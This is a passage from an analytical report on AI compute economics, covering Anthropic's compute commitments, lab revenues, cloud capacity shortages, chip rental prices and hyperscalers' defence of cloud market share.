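The first column adds up to the $518 billion in KSL's headline. The second is close to the $630 billion that *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives for seven contracts. Kahn's lower figure of $475 billion covers the cloud contracts but not the Broadcom leases.

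The reported totals of $750 billion and $800 billion include capacity that is further off. Parekh gets to $750 billion from the September draft by adding as much as $86 billion for Nscale and Lambda and as much as $150 billion for deals still under negotiation. The October prospectus estimates that further TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 will cost $125 billion to $150 billion. Adding this to the seven contracts gives $761 billion to $786 billion, roughly the $800 billion Mowshowitz reports.

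Forlini gives a total of $542 billion to $567 billion. She adds the same later capacity to agreements worth $417 billion, so her total must leave out some of the contracts in the table.

The amendments give the broadest count of Anthropic's commitments. The first, on November 2, put all purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, including short-term commitments and leases that hadn't begun. Almost all of that was for compute and infrastructure. The second raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic expects about half of the total to fall due by the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

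Some of these commitments are firmer than others. About 80% of the $518 billion was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use, which is what remains after subtracting the SpaceX and AMD deals. Tully puts the non-cancelable share of his $630 billion total at 70%, or $441 billion. 吕 reports that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion carries termination rights or depends on conditions the parties haven't yet met, such as a partner raising the money or getting a permit. The $441 billion is therefore a better measure of what Anthropic had firmly committed by October than the larger totals.

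### Long commitments and customers who can leave

Anthropic's customers have promised it far less. Its backlog was $13.8 billion at the end of September, according to Sacra. That is about 20% of the $69.8 billion Anthropic was committed to pay over the following 12 months, and less than 2% of the $895.4 billion. About 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage. Kahn reports that many contracts let customers reduce their use or leave with little or no notice.

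Customers do shift spending between AI providers. Sacra cites a *Forbes* report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Anthropic has been offering lower prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums. Its contract backlog grew by $3 billion in the third quarter, so some have accepted, but the total backlog is still smaller than one quarter's revenue.

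Anthropic's small backlog means that it carries most of the risk that use will fall. Amazon and Google have moved much of that risk to Anthropic by requiring minimum payments, and Anthropic has passed very little of it on to its customers. The small backlog doesn't mean that those customers are dissatisfied. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September as a year earlier, and a business whose needs are changing that quickly has good reason not to commit to a fixed amount.

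Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the 12 months from October, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. If compute continued to cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would need about $120 billion of revenue over that period. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's revenue was running at $80 billion a year by the end of October. Anthropic could pay from savings for a while, since it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments even before it sold shares to the public.

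Anthropic's $69.8 billion plan is smaller than its past spending growth would imply. Josh You finds in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's spending has grown about fourfold each year, while OpenAI's has roughly tripled. If Anthropic's spending kept growing at that rate from the third quarter of 2026, it would spend about $101 billion over the next 12 months. It had committed to about 70% of that amount and could decide on the rest later.

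This fits Dario Amodei's argument that a lab should limit its purchases in case demand falls short. According to EconoTimes, he told a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects growth to exceed about nine times out of ten. If so, Anthropic has committed to buy less compute than it expects to need. But he made the remark before Anthropic signed most of these contracts, and a company seeking investors has reason to appear prudent.

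### OpenAI's 2025 accounts

OpenAI's 2025 financial statements, as published in the press, show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, so payments from customers covered less than 40% of costs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute bill was about $16.3 billion, a little under half of those costs.

Epoch AI splits that bill evenly between R&D and inference, which would put inference at about $8 billion, or 62 cents per dollar of revenue. On that split, OpenAI's revenue would have covered the cost of running its models, and the loss would have come from R&D compute and other expenses such as salaries. Investors who funded that loss were financing new models and the company's growth more than its existing service.

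The accounts are a poor guide to OpenAI's position in late 2026. Anthropic's compute also cost more than its revenue in 2025, but within six months its revenue exceeded its compute costs.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Some critics argue that contracts like these are circular. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all renting the cloud company's servers. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue and owns shares in a fast-growing customer, but nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything. If investors value both companies more highly because of that revenue, the companies can raise more money and repeat the deal.

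Between 2023 and 2025, Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest another $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later. If it invests the full amount, its total of $33 billion will equal about 30% of Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* also describes a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute, so Amazon could lend Anthropic money when its bills for that compute come due.

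The AI chipmaker AMD has agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock and to supply capacity that the companies expect to be worth more than $20 billion. Such deals give suppliers a stake in Anthropic but little formal control. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners.

So far, however, Anthropic hasn't needed money from its suppliers to cover its compute bill. In the first nine months of 2026, it had $33.2 billion of revenue and a compute bill of $18.8 billion. Some of that revenue may have come from suppliers, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also buy Anthropic's models. But Sacra reports that the five largest customers together accounted for about 25% of revenue. Even if all five were suppliers, other customers paid about $24.9 billion, more than the whole compute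 bill.

The cash figures support the same conclusion. Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion in net cash over those nine months. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion. Anthropic therefore still had most of what its suppliers had invested, or had replaced it with other investors' money, rather than simply returning it to the suppliers as rent.

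This reply is much weaker for OpenAI in 2025. Its revenue was smaller than Epoch AI's estimate of its compute bill, so investors' money probably had to cover part of that bill. The reply may become weaker for Anthropic too, because the payments due over the next year equal almost 90% of its revenue at October's annual rate, and it also has salaries and other costs. If sales don't grow fast enough, Anthropic will have to use the money it has raised, some of which came from the companies it will be paying.

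Owning shares in a customer also adds to a supplier's losses if the customer fails. If demand for Claude fell so far that Anthropic couldn't pay, Amazon would lose expected revenue and much of the value of its stake. It would have to find new tenants for the servers, probably when other labs were cutting back too. A backlog spread across many customers would protect Amazon more than a take-or-pay clause, which helps only if the customer can pay.

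## What measured demand for AI services shows

Anthropic and OpenAI can keep paying for their compute only if their customers keep buying AI services. Most measures of that demand have risen steeply. The models process many more tokens, Anthropic's revenue has multiplied, cloud capacity has sold out and rents on some older chips have gone up. Growing use supports the inference bet, but it also supports the capability bet if improving models are the main reason for it.

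### Tokens processed

Google reported that it processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in April 2024, 480 trillion a year later and more than 1.3 quadrillion by October 2025. More recently, Amazon reported that Bedrock's token volume had grown to nearly seventeen times its level a year earlier, while Fortune 500 spending on the service had grown to nearly seven times. If both figures cover the same customers, the average price of a token fell by almost 60% in a year.

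Token counts exaggerate the growth in useful work when customers move from chatbots to agents, because an agent usually sends the model the whole conversation again at every step. If a task takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the finished conversation is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has received about 5 million input tokens, most of them cheap repeats from the cache.

Some use is wasteful. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) repeats an AI consultant's story about a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. That would have been about an eighth of Anthropic's monthly revenue at its late-May rate, so the story may be exaggerated. But waste is still a weakness in the demand figures, because customers can cut it without losing anything they value.

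Better models can also reduce the cost of useful work. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, customers pay 40% less per task with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5. Customers would have to give the new model two-thirds more tasks for Anthropic to earn the same revenue from them.

### Revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI

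Labs often report a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives Anthropic's run rate up to May 2026, and Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026) gives later figures from the company's filings.

| Date | Anthropic's run rate |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | $1 billion |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion |
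| February 2026 | $14 billion |
| April 2026 | $30 billion |
| Late May 2026 | $47 billion |
| End of September 2026 | about $71 billion |
| End of October 2026 | about $81 billion |

The run rate grew by an average of about 39% a month from January to May and about 11% a month from June to September. It then rose 14% in October.

Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription fees. One busy month can therefore raise the run rate a great deal. The run rate can also include fees from customers who Anthropic later finds were breaking its rules. Anthropic warns investors that growth in the run rate will slow, perhaps sharply.

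Quarterly revenue is more reliable, and its growth had already slowed. Nolan reports growth of about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. The quarterly increase in dollars also fell, from about $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion, so the larger base doesn't fully explain the slowdown. Mowshowitz attributes it to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with rivals', and mentions claims that customers use AI less in the summer.

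OpenAI's growth stopped later in the year. Its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below its internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The report attributed the stall partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that revenue had grown 50% between the second and third quarters, and that company insiders said it stalled because customers weren't increasing their spending.

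Demand for AI as a whole was still growing. If OpenAI's run rate stayed near $50 billion through October, the two labs' combined run rate rose 8% that month, from about $121 billion to $131 billion, with all of the increase coming from Anthropic.

Comparisons of the two labs' revenue are approximate. Futurum Group points out that when a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, including the cloud company's share. If the customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic reports $100, while a lab that counted only what it received would report $80.

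The common objection that investors are subsidizing this use, and that demand would fall if customers had to pay the full cost, applies mainly to free users in OpenAI's case. Epoch AI cites press reports that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion of its 2025 inference budget on paying users and about $4 billion on free ones. Its revenue was about $13.1 billion, so it spent about 34 cents on inference for paying users per dollar of revenue. Anthropic spent about 15 cents per dollar of revenue on serving customers in early 2026.

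On average, neither company sells tokens to paying customers for less than the cost of compute, although some heavy users on fixed-price subscriptions may cost more than they pay. If OpenAI had to limit free use, its token volume could drop sharply while its revenue barely changed. Advertising might make such limits unnecessary. Epoch AI estimates that ads could bring in $2 billion to $15 billion a year without user growth.

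### Sold-out capacity

Amazon has sold most of its large blocks of committed cloud capacity through 2027 and some for 2028, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026). Amazon keeps some capacity free for Bedrock and for customers who rent by the hour, but software engineers still report trouble getting ordinary virtual machines on demand from Amazon and other cloud companies. That part of the shortage may have little to do with AI models, because ordinary machines compete with AI servers for memory and electricity.

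Much of the committed capacity has gone to a few labs, which may want it for training rather than serving users. The cloud companies' own use also adds to the shortage. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) describes both commercial and internal demand as exceeding supply.

A shortage can also result from slow construction. S&P Global identifies electrical power as the main constraint on new capacity. Suppose a cloud company plans to have 10 gigawatts of capacity by 2027, but customers want 8 and the company can get power for only 6. It will sell out and accurately report unmet demand, even though its plan would have left 2 gigawatts unused. Selling out therefore shows that demand exceeds the capacity a company managed to build, but doesn't show that demand would fill all the capacity it wants to build.

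Double ordering would make the shortage look worse than it is. A customer who needs one gigawatt and doubts that any supplier will deliver on time might reserve a gigawatt from each of three suppliers, then cancel two. Outsiders can't see how common this is, but take-or-pay contracts make double ordering expensive. The risk is greater with contracts that are easy to leave, such as Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX.

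### Idle capacity during a shortage

Some of the capacity that customers can't get may be sitting idle in machines that others have rented. Kingsley (2026), in *Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads*, models a small inference site with 720 chips. Useful output is the theoretical maximum multiplied by a series of factors:

0.85 × 0.88 × 0.94 × 0.97 × 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.596

The site delivers 59.6% of its maximum output. Most of the loss comes from idle time, since the chips are busy 85% of the time, and from the 12% of capacity the operator holds back for sudden bursts of requests. The rest comes from poorly filled machines, maintenance, and responses that arrive too late or aren't good enough.

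Customers can reduce this loss by sharing machines, because their busiest moments don't all coincide. If n similar customers share a site and the correlation between their demand is ρ, Kingsley estimates that idle time and the reserve shrink by a factor of

√((1 + (n − 1) × ρ) ÷ n)

With eight customers and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 0.62 and useful output rises to 66.9% of the maximum. Most of Kingsley's inputs are assumptions, so the result illustrates how a site can be fully rented yet partly idle but doesn't measure how often that happens.

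In *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure*, Microsoft researchers St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues (2026) use real data, though from only one hour of peak traffic in one region. They separate requests by input length so that short requests don't share machines with very long ones. About 70% of requests were short, and the machines handling them could process 14 times as many requests at once as the machines handling the longest ones. Separating the traffic roughly halved the number of chips needed to serve it.

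Their account also explains how an operator could keep buying chips that it doesn't need:

1. A few very long requests hold up many short ones.
2. The slowest response times get worse, which cloud operators usually treat as a sign that they need more machines.
3. The operator adds machines, but they help only a small number of requests and spend much of their time underused.
4. Long requests still hold up short ones, so the operator continues to see the same warning.

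Some of the shortage that cloud companies report could therefore come from how they schedule requests. But better scheduling would provide a one-time saving, while demand keeps growing. Anthropic's compute spending has been quadrupling each year, and at that rate, halving the chips needed for a given amount of work would offset about six months of growth. Lower serving costs could also increase use. Idle capacity gives more reason to doubt that the purchases are urgent than that customers want AI.

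### Rents on older chips

Rental data provide evidence of demand that doesn't depend on executives' statements. Nvidia announced the A100 chip in 2020, and two newer generations have since replaced it. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a study by Ornn, which sells data on compute prices, reports that the hourly rent for an A100 rose 20% between March and September 2026. The share of listed A100s being rented rose from 74% to 90%, even though the number listed grew 13%. These two changes imply that customers were renting about 37% more A100s than six months earlier.

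The A100 is a poor chip for frontier training. It performs about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ sixteen-bit operations per second, so a run the size of Grok 4's would need about 740,000 of them for 100 days at 25% utilization, all on one network. A developer short of electricity would do much better to use its power for newer chips, which do more work per watt.

Serving a modest model is much easier. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, from OpenAI, fits in the memory of a single A100 and uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token. Ornn calculates that an A100 running at full capacity can produce a million output tokens for $0.12, compared with $0.27 for the newer H100. The exact gap is uncertain because the comparison combines tests of different software setups. The A100 rents for less, and it has about 60% of the H100's memory bandwidth but only a third of its arithmetic speed, so it lags less at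 generating answers than at training. For Llama 2 70B, which uses all of its parameters for every token, the H100 is slightly cheaper.

If chips that are nearly useless for frontier training are in demand, renters must want them for other uses, most obviously inference. This favors the inference bet. It also makes a training cluster a safer purchase if its owner can rent out the chips for inference once they are too old for frontier runs. The A100's record fits the six-year life that Alphabet assumes for its servers, at least for that generation.

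However, Ornn doesn't establish that demand for open-weight models caused the rise in A100 rents. Older chips are also useful for experiments, small training runs and the attempts that reinforcement learning requires. Customers may also be renting them only because they can't get newer ones. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, offers that explanation for a 22% jump in H100 rents, from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour, in the month to early September.

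The price data are noisy as well. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October completed rentals averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The rental average was up 4.6% from a month earlier, which implies about $2.62 in mid-September, far below the $3.28 that Ornn had published for the start of that month. Splicing the two series together would therefore show rents falling, even though both series rose.

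Prices for longer contracts suggest that high rents won't last for every chip. Ornn's estimated prices for five-year rentals imply that in the fourth and fifth years, an H100 will rent for 47% of its current one-month price and a B200, from the following generation, for 31%. The figure for the A100 is 74%, perhaps because it has already lost most of the value it had as a training chip. These prices are analysts' estimates, not binding offers.

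### Current models and better ones

New models replace old ones quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models six months old or less, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). Forlini reports that Google's Neon model, released in late November 2026, was already gaining share by early December on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they probably switch faster than most businesses.

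Customers are more loyal to a supplier than to a model. In June, PitchBook (2026), a financial research company, estimated that Anthropic's existing customers would spend 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as a year earlier. Sacra put the actual figure at about nine times, even though most of the models those customers had started with no longer brought in much revenue.

A company has trouble recovering a model's development cost if the model is soon replaced. Epoch AI examined all of OpenAI's products from August to December 2025, the four months when GPT-5 was the company's main model.

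| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Inference compute | $4 billion |
| Gross profit | about $2 billion |
| R&D in the four months before GPT-5's release | about $5 billion |

Salaries, marketing and administration used up the remaining $2 billion or so, before counting any share for Microsoft. Even without those costs, GPT-5 would have needed about ten months at the same rate of profit to repay the $5 billion. Counting four months of R&D is somewhat arbitrary, since some of the work went into later models and some of GPT-5's success came from earlier research, but Epoch AI considers it conservative.

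GPT-5's life was short partly because Google released a strong competitor within three months. If larger training runs no longer helped any lab, models would stay competitive for longer and might earn back more of their cost, provided that competition didn't push prices down. Ornn finds that the cheapest open-weight model can often complete a task for about a fifth of the cost of a closed model with a similar benchmark score. If capabilities plateaued, open-weight models might catch up completely. Cloud companies could then still earn money by running them, while the labs lost much of their revenue. The bet on inference demand is therefore safer for data-center owners than for labs.

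So far, customers have kept paying for the leading models. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms, several of which release open-weight models, earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The gap in use is probably smaller, because other companies can run an open-weight model without paying its developer. But the revenue gap suggests many customers value something the cheaper models don't provide, whether higher quality, reliability or support.

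The rapid switching doesn't prove that demand depends on continual improvement. If a lab offers a better model at the same price, nearly everyone will take it, including people who would have been happy with the old one. Measuring how much demand depends on improvement would require knowing what happens to total use when better models stop arriving.

*TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI's ARR Growth* (TickerTrends, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's revenue run rate rose 13.4% in the four weeks to September 24, a period that included the release of GPT-6 Astra, but only 1.9% between October 2 and November 25. TickerTrends sells this kind of tracking, and its estimate of $56 billion is higher than the Wall Street Journal's figure of $50 billion, but both sources show growth almost stopping.

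OpenAI's revenue stopped growing but didn't fall. Customers kept paying for what they already used, but apparently needed a better product before they would spend more. This is weak evidence, since it covers one company for two months, and some of the spending OpenAI hoped for may have gone to Anthropic. If the pattern holds more widely, demand for today's models could support today's data centers without justifying the ones under construction. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of efficient open-weight ones. Filling that capacity would require much more use than the labs have now. The added use could come from better models, lower prices, or businesses slowly learning to use the models they already have.

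### The DeepSeek episode

In January 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run for V3, the model it built R1 on, cost $5.6 million. That figure excluded earlier experiments and the additional training that turned V3 into R1, but many investors concluded that labs could match the best models with far fewer chips. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing nearly $600 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to that time.

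The hyperscalers didn't cut their budgets. Meta had announced its plan for the year three days before the crash and repeated it two days afterward. Alphabet and Amazon announced theirs in early February, and all three spent more than planned.

| Company | Plan for 2025, announced in January or February | Actual capex in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $100 billion | $128 billion |
| Alphabet | about $75 billion | $91 billion |
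| Meta | $60–65 billion | $72 billion |

A year later, according to S&P Global, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft were projecting $495 billion of capex for 2026, up 61% from 2025.

Satya Nadella responded to DeepSeek by citing the Jevons paradox, arguing that cheaper AI would raise total use. His argument depends on how strongly use responds to price. If a new method cuts the compute needed for each task to a tenth, total compute rises only if people give AI more than ten times as many tasks, or harder ones that need more compute. DeepSeek's R1 model used many more tokens per answer than an ordinary chatbot because it wrote out long chains of reasoning first.

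This reasoning supports the inference bet, and the growth in use since then fits it. But the same budgets would have made sense to a company betting on capability. A lab that learned to train a given model with a tenth of the compute could use the method to train a much better model with all its compute. A company defending its market share had no reason to cut spending unless its rivals did, especially if cheaper models were about to bring in more cloud customers.

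The episode is evidence against the belief that hyperscalers were building only because each good model had to be expensive. It can't show how much of the later spending was a response to cheaper AI, because models also improved during 2025 and labs signed very large compute contracts.

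## Company comparisons and the defense of cloud market share

The hyperscalers' response to DeepSeek fits all three bets, but comparing companies with different businesses can help distinguish the bets. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet have large cloud businesses to protect, while Meta spends on a similar scale with little or no cloud business.

### Cloud shares and growth

Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimates each supplier's share of business spending on cloud infrastructure. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports the firm's estimates for the third quarter of 2026, when the market reached $168 billion. The table shows these estimates alongside the companies' own revenue figures.

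| Cloud business | Share, third quarter of 2025 | Share, third quarter of 2026 | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | 29% | 26% | $46.0 billion | 39% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20% | 19% | $33.2 billion | 48% |
| Google Cloud | 13% | 16% | $30.7 billion | 103% |
| Whole market | | | $168 billion | 55% |

The growth rates match the companies' accounts. Amazon reported 39% for AWS, Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* release gives 48% for Azure, and Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) cites Alphabet's earnings report for Google Cloud's 103%. Until this quarter, Microsoft had published Azure's growth rate but not its quarterly revenue, according to Bishop's *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (2026).

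Azure grew faster than AWS but still lost share, because the market grew faster than either. Google Cloud's quarterly revenue rose by $15.5 billion in a year and AWS's rose by $13 billion, although AWS had started more than twice as large.

Amazon is losing market share faster than before. Lightwave's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google command 63% of the cloud infrastructure services market* (2025) puts its share at just over 32% in 2021 and just under 30% in 2025, so it lost about as much in the past year as in the previous four. The three leaders' combined share rose from 61% to 63% in the two years to the third quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). It has since fallen to about 61%.

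Synergy's definition of the market doesn't exactly match the companies' reporting. For example, Google Cloud's revenue includes office software such as business Gmail. Google's 16% share implies about $27 billion of infrastructure sales, less than the $30.7 billion the division reported.

AI labs can also shift these shares substantially by changing suppliers. Amazon lost three points of the market, which is about $5 billion a quarter. Anthropic alone spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter. Buying half of that from a different supplier would have moved almost three points of share, even if no ordinary business had changed its cloud provider.

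### Why share might be worth defending

Changing cloud providers is slow and expensive. A company usually writes its programs around one provider's databases and security settings, and trains its staff to use them. To leave, it has to copy its data, rewrite and test its programs, and often pay both providers during the changeover. A provider that keeps a customer now may therefore keep it for many years.

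The providers are also competing for companies that haven't yet moved to the cloud. According to *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026), Andy Jassy told investors in October that about 85% of global IT spending still goes to equipment on companies' own premises, and that reversing the proportion will take 10 to 20 years. If those companies choose a provider partly for its AI, Amazon could lose ordinary storage and database revenue well into the 2040s by having too little AI capacity now.

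Jassy describes AWS as a self-reinforcing cycle:

1. Customers put their applications and data in AWS.
2. They run AI models near that data.
3. The AI work needs more ordinary computing, storage and networking, for example when an agent searches a database or runs a program.
4. AWS uses the revenue to improve its services, which attracts more customers.

Matt Garman, who runs AWS, made the same argument in a post quoted in *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026). Executives at Microsoft and Alphabet have also reported that AI customers buy more of their ordinary services, as S&P Global noted in March.

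The pattern is probably real, since agents need storage and ordinary processors. But the executives' statements don't show how much of the extra spending AI causes. A fast-growing company tends to buy more AI and more storage, and might have bought the storage without AI. A fair test would compare customers that adopted AI with similar customers that didn't.

The cost of moving data is also a weaker reason to run AI near that data than Jassy's account might suggest. The median request in SemiAnalysis' coding benchmark had 142,000 input tokens, or roughly 0.6 megabytes of text. A million such requests would total about 570 gigabytes, and sending them to a rival's models would cost about $51 at nine cents per gigabyte, a typical list price for moving data out of a cloud. Delay matters little too, since an agent that looked up 50 records one after another, with a 40-millisecond round trip for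 each, would take two extra seconds.

Security rules are a better reason than data transfer to run a model on the cloud that already holds a customer's data. A bank that has spent years deciding which employees and programs may read each database can apply the same permissions to a model on that cloud, but it would have to build and audit new controls to send customers' records elsewhere. Data transfer matters more when a customer trains a model on a very large archive.

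Amazon has also given customers less reason to leave AWS for a particular model. In the third quarter, it added new models from OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai to Bedrock. Customers can change models without moving their data or other software, which helps Amazon as long as switching clouds remains hard.

Cloud providers' own chips and models may make it harder for customers to leave. S&P Global warns that they increase the risk of lock-in, where a customer becomes dependent on one provider. For example, Amazon lets customers combine their own data with the training data for its Nova models. A customer that built its products around the resulting model might find leaving AWS much harder than a customer that used Claude, which several clouds sell.

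### Capacity as a condition of winning contracts

A provider may need available capacity to compete for the largest customers at all. A lab that needs a gigawatt by next summer can't sign with a provider that won't have room until 2029, however good its databases are.

Neoclouds, newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, show how much business a supplier can win with capacity alone. CoreWeave's quarterly cloud revenue grew from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in the two years to the end of 2025, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. SpaceX now ranks sixth in Synergy's figures with a 3% share, or about $5 billion a quarter. At the full fee, Anthropic's first contract with SpaceX would account for $3.75 billion of that.

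CoreWeave and SpaceX won this business without many corporate customers already storing data with them. Their success supports the idea that a cloud company short of capacity will lose contracts. But it also suggests that labs, which account for much of the new demand, care less about being close to existing data than Jassy's cycle implies. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

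A cloud company that has built too little capacity can sometimes keep a customer by renting more from a neocloud and reselling it. Jassy told investors that this lowers a cloud provider's operating margin by about 35 percentage points compared with leasing a data center long-term. AWS earned $17.8 billion of operating income on $46 billion of revenue in the third quarter, a margin of about 39%. If the 35-point difference applied to its average business, AWS would keep about $4 of profit from $100 of sales on rented capacity, compared with $39 on its own capacity.

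Jassy was promoting Amazon's strategy of owning or leasing most of its capacity, so the figure may be on the high side. Even a much smaller difference would give a provider good reason to build before its customers are ready to sign. It also means that a provider short of capacity can sometimes keep a customer but lose most of the profit on that customer's AI work.

### What executives tell investors

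Executives talk to investors partly to defend their budgets. After the October results, Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day, erasing about $500 billion of market value, even though its cloud revenue had doubled. Chittum calls it the company's worst trading day ever. Amazon's shares fell roughly 7%, while Microsoft's rose about 4%. Earnings that missed forecasts and slower growth in Google's search business contributed to the falls, along with concern about AI spending. Even so, an executive who has just reported negative free cash flow has good reason to emphasize signed contracts and waiting customers.

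Microsoft's backlog shows how this emphasis can mislead. Microsoft reported that its commercial backlog had risen 73% in a year to $677 billion, which implies about $391 billion a year earlier. Most of that growth came in the last quarter of 2025, when OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services and the backlog reached $625 billion. Over the next nine months it grew only 8%.

**Amazon** CEO Andy Jassy presents the company's spending mainly as a response to customer demand. He said that inference accounts for "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue, and that Bedrock could become as large as EC2, AWS's service for renting out ordinary computing. He also expects customers to have several comparably good models to choose from soon. If he is right, Amazon risks little by having no leading model of its own.

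According to Millward, Jassy also said that Amazon has planned its capex for the next eight to ten quarters and can see very large capacity deals into 2029. These statements fit an inference bet better than a capability bet, but they are also consistent with a good deal of training. If inference were 60% of AWS's AI revenue, most of the remaining 40% could come from labs training their next models.

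Amazon doesn't seem to be aiming for a particular market share. Jassy expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. If the market kept growing 55% a year and AWS grew 40%, AWS's share would fall from 26% to about 21% by the third quarter of 2028. Amazon may expect the market's growth to slow, or it may be content to lose share in such a fast-growing market. Amazon also plans to offer its Trainium chips outside AWS by the end of 2027, according to 鲍. Some buyers might put them in data centers that compete with AWS, which makes this an odd plan for a company concerned mainly with its cloud share.

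**Microsoft.** Satya Nadella puts more weight on Microsoft's own software. In July he told investors that models are "an input" to a business and promoted Microsoft's products as a way to work with any of them (Millward 2026, *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*). In October he said the number of customers paying by usage for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, had grown more than 75% in a quarter (Millward 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). He also said use of paid credits for agents on GitHub, Microsoft's service for programmers, had more than doubled. Nadella gave growth rates for both but not the amounts, which could still be small compared with Azure's $33.2 billion.

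This emphasis fits the flexible fleet that Nadella described in his 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel. If customers may switch models and Microsoft's own products need more inference each quarter, a site that suits only one lab's training runs is a poor investment. But Microsoft still aims to build frontier models, and its Superintelligence Team was to be among the first users of the Maia 200 chip.

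Alphabet has to divide its capacity among its cloud customers, its own products and DeepMind, and it doesn't disclose how much DeepMind gets for research. According to Xinhua's report on the October results, chief executive Sundar Pichai credited AI for the fastest growth in search queries in five years and said the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users.

Search is the most valuable business Alphabet has to defend. It brought in $63.4 billion in the quarter, about twice as much as the cloud. Search revenue grew 12%, down from 19% in the first quarter, and Chittum reports that investors fear AI could be hurting the business. If Alphabet fears losing search users to chatbots, it has a strong defensive reason to buy inference capacity. In the cloud, Alphabet is taking customers from rivals more than it is protecting its own.

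Alphabet's sales of capacity to Anthropic, which competes directly with DeepMind, are better evidence of its priorities than Pichai's remarks. If Alphabet were buying compute mainly to build the best model, it would have good reason to keep the chips for DeepMind. However, it may have had enough for both, and Anthropic's payments help fund DeepMind's compute.

**Meta.** Meta expects its costly Muse models to become more than ten times as cost-efficient to run within a year. Fitzgerald quotes executives as saying this would make Muse profitable once its revenue is "at scale". If Meta succeeds, the machines that now serve Muse could do roughly ten times as much work. Meta would then need about ten times as much use to keep them all busy, or other work for them, such as training. Its growing budget therefore implies that it expects very rapid growth in use, a large need for training compute,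 or both.

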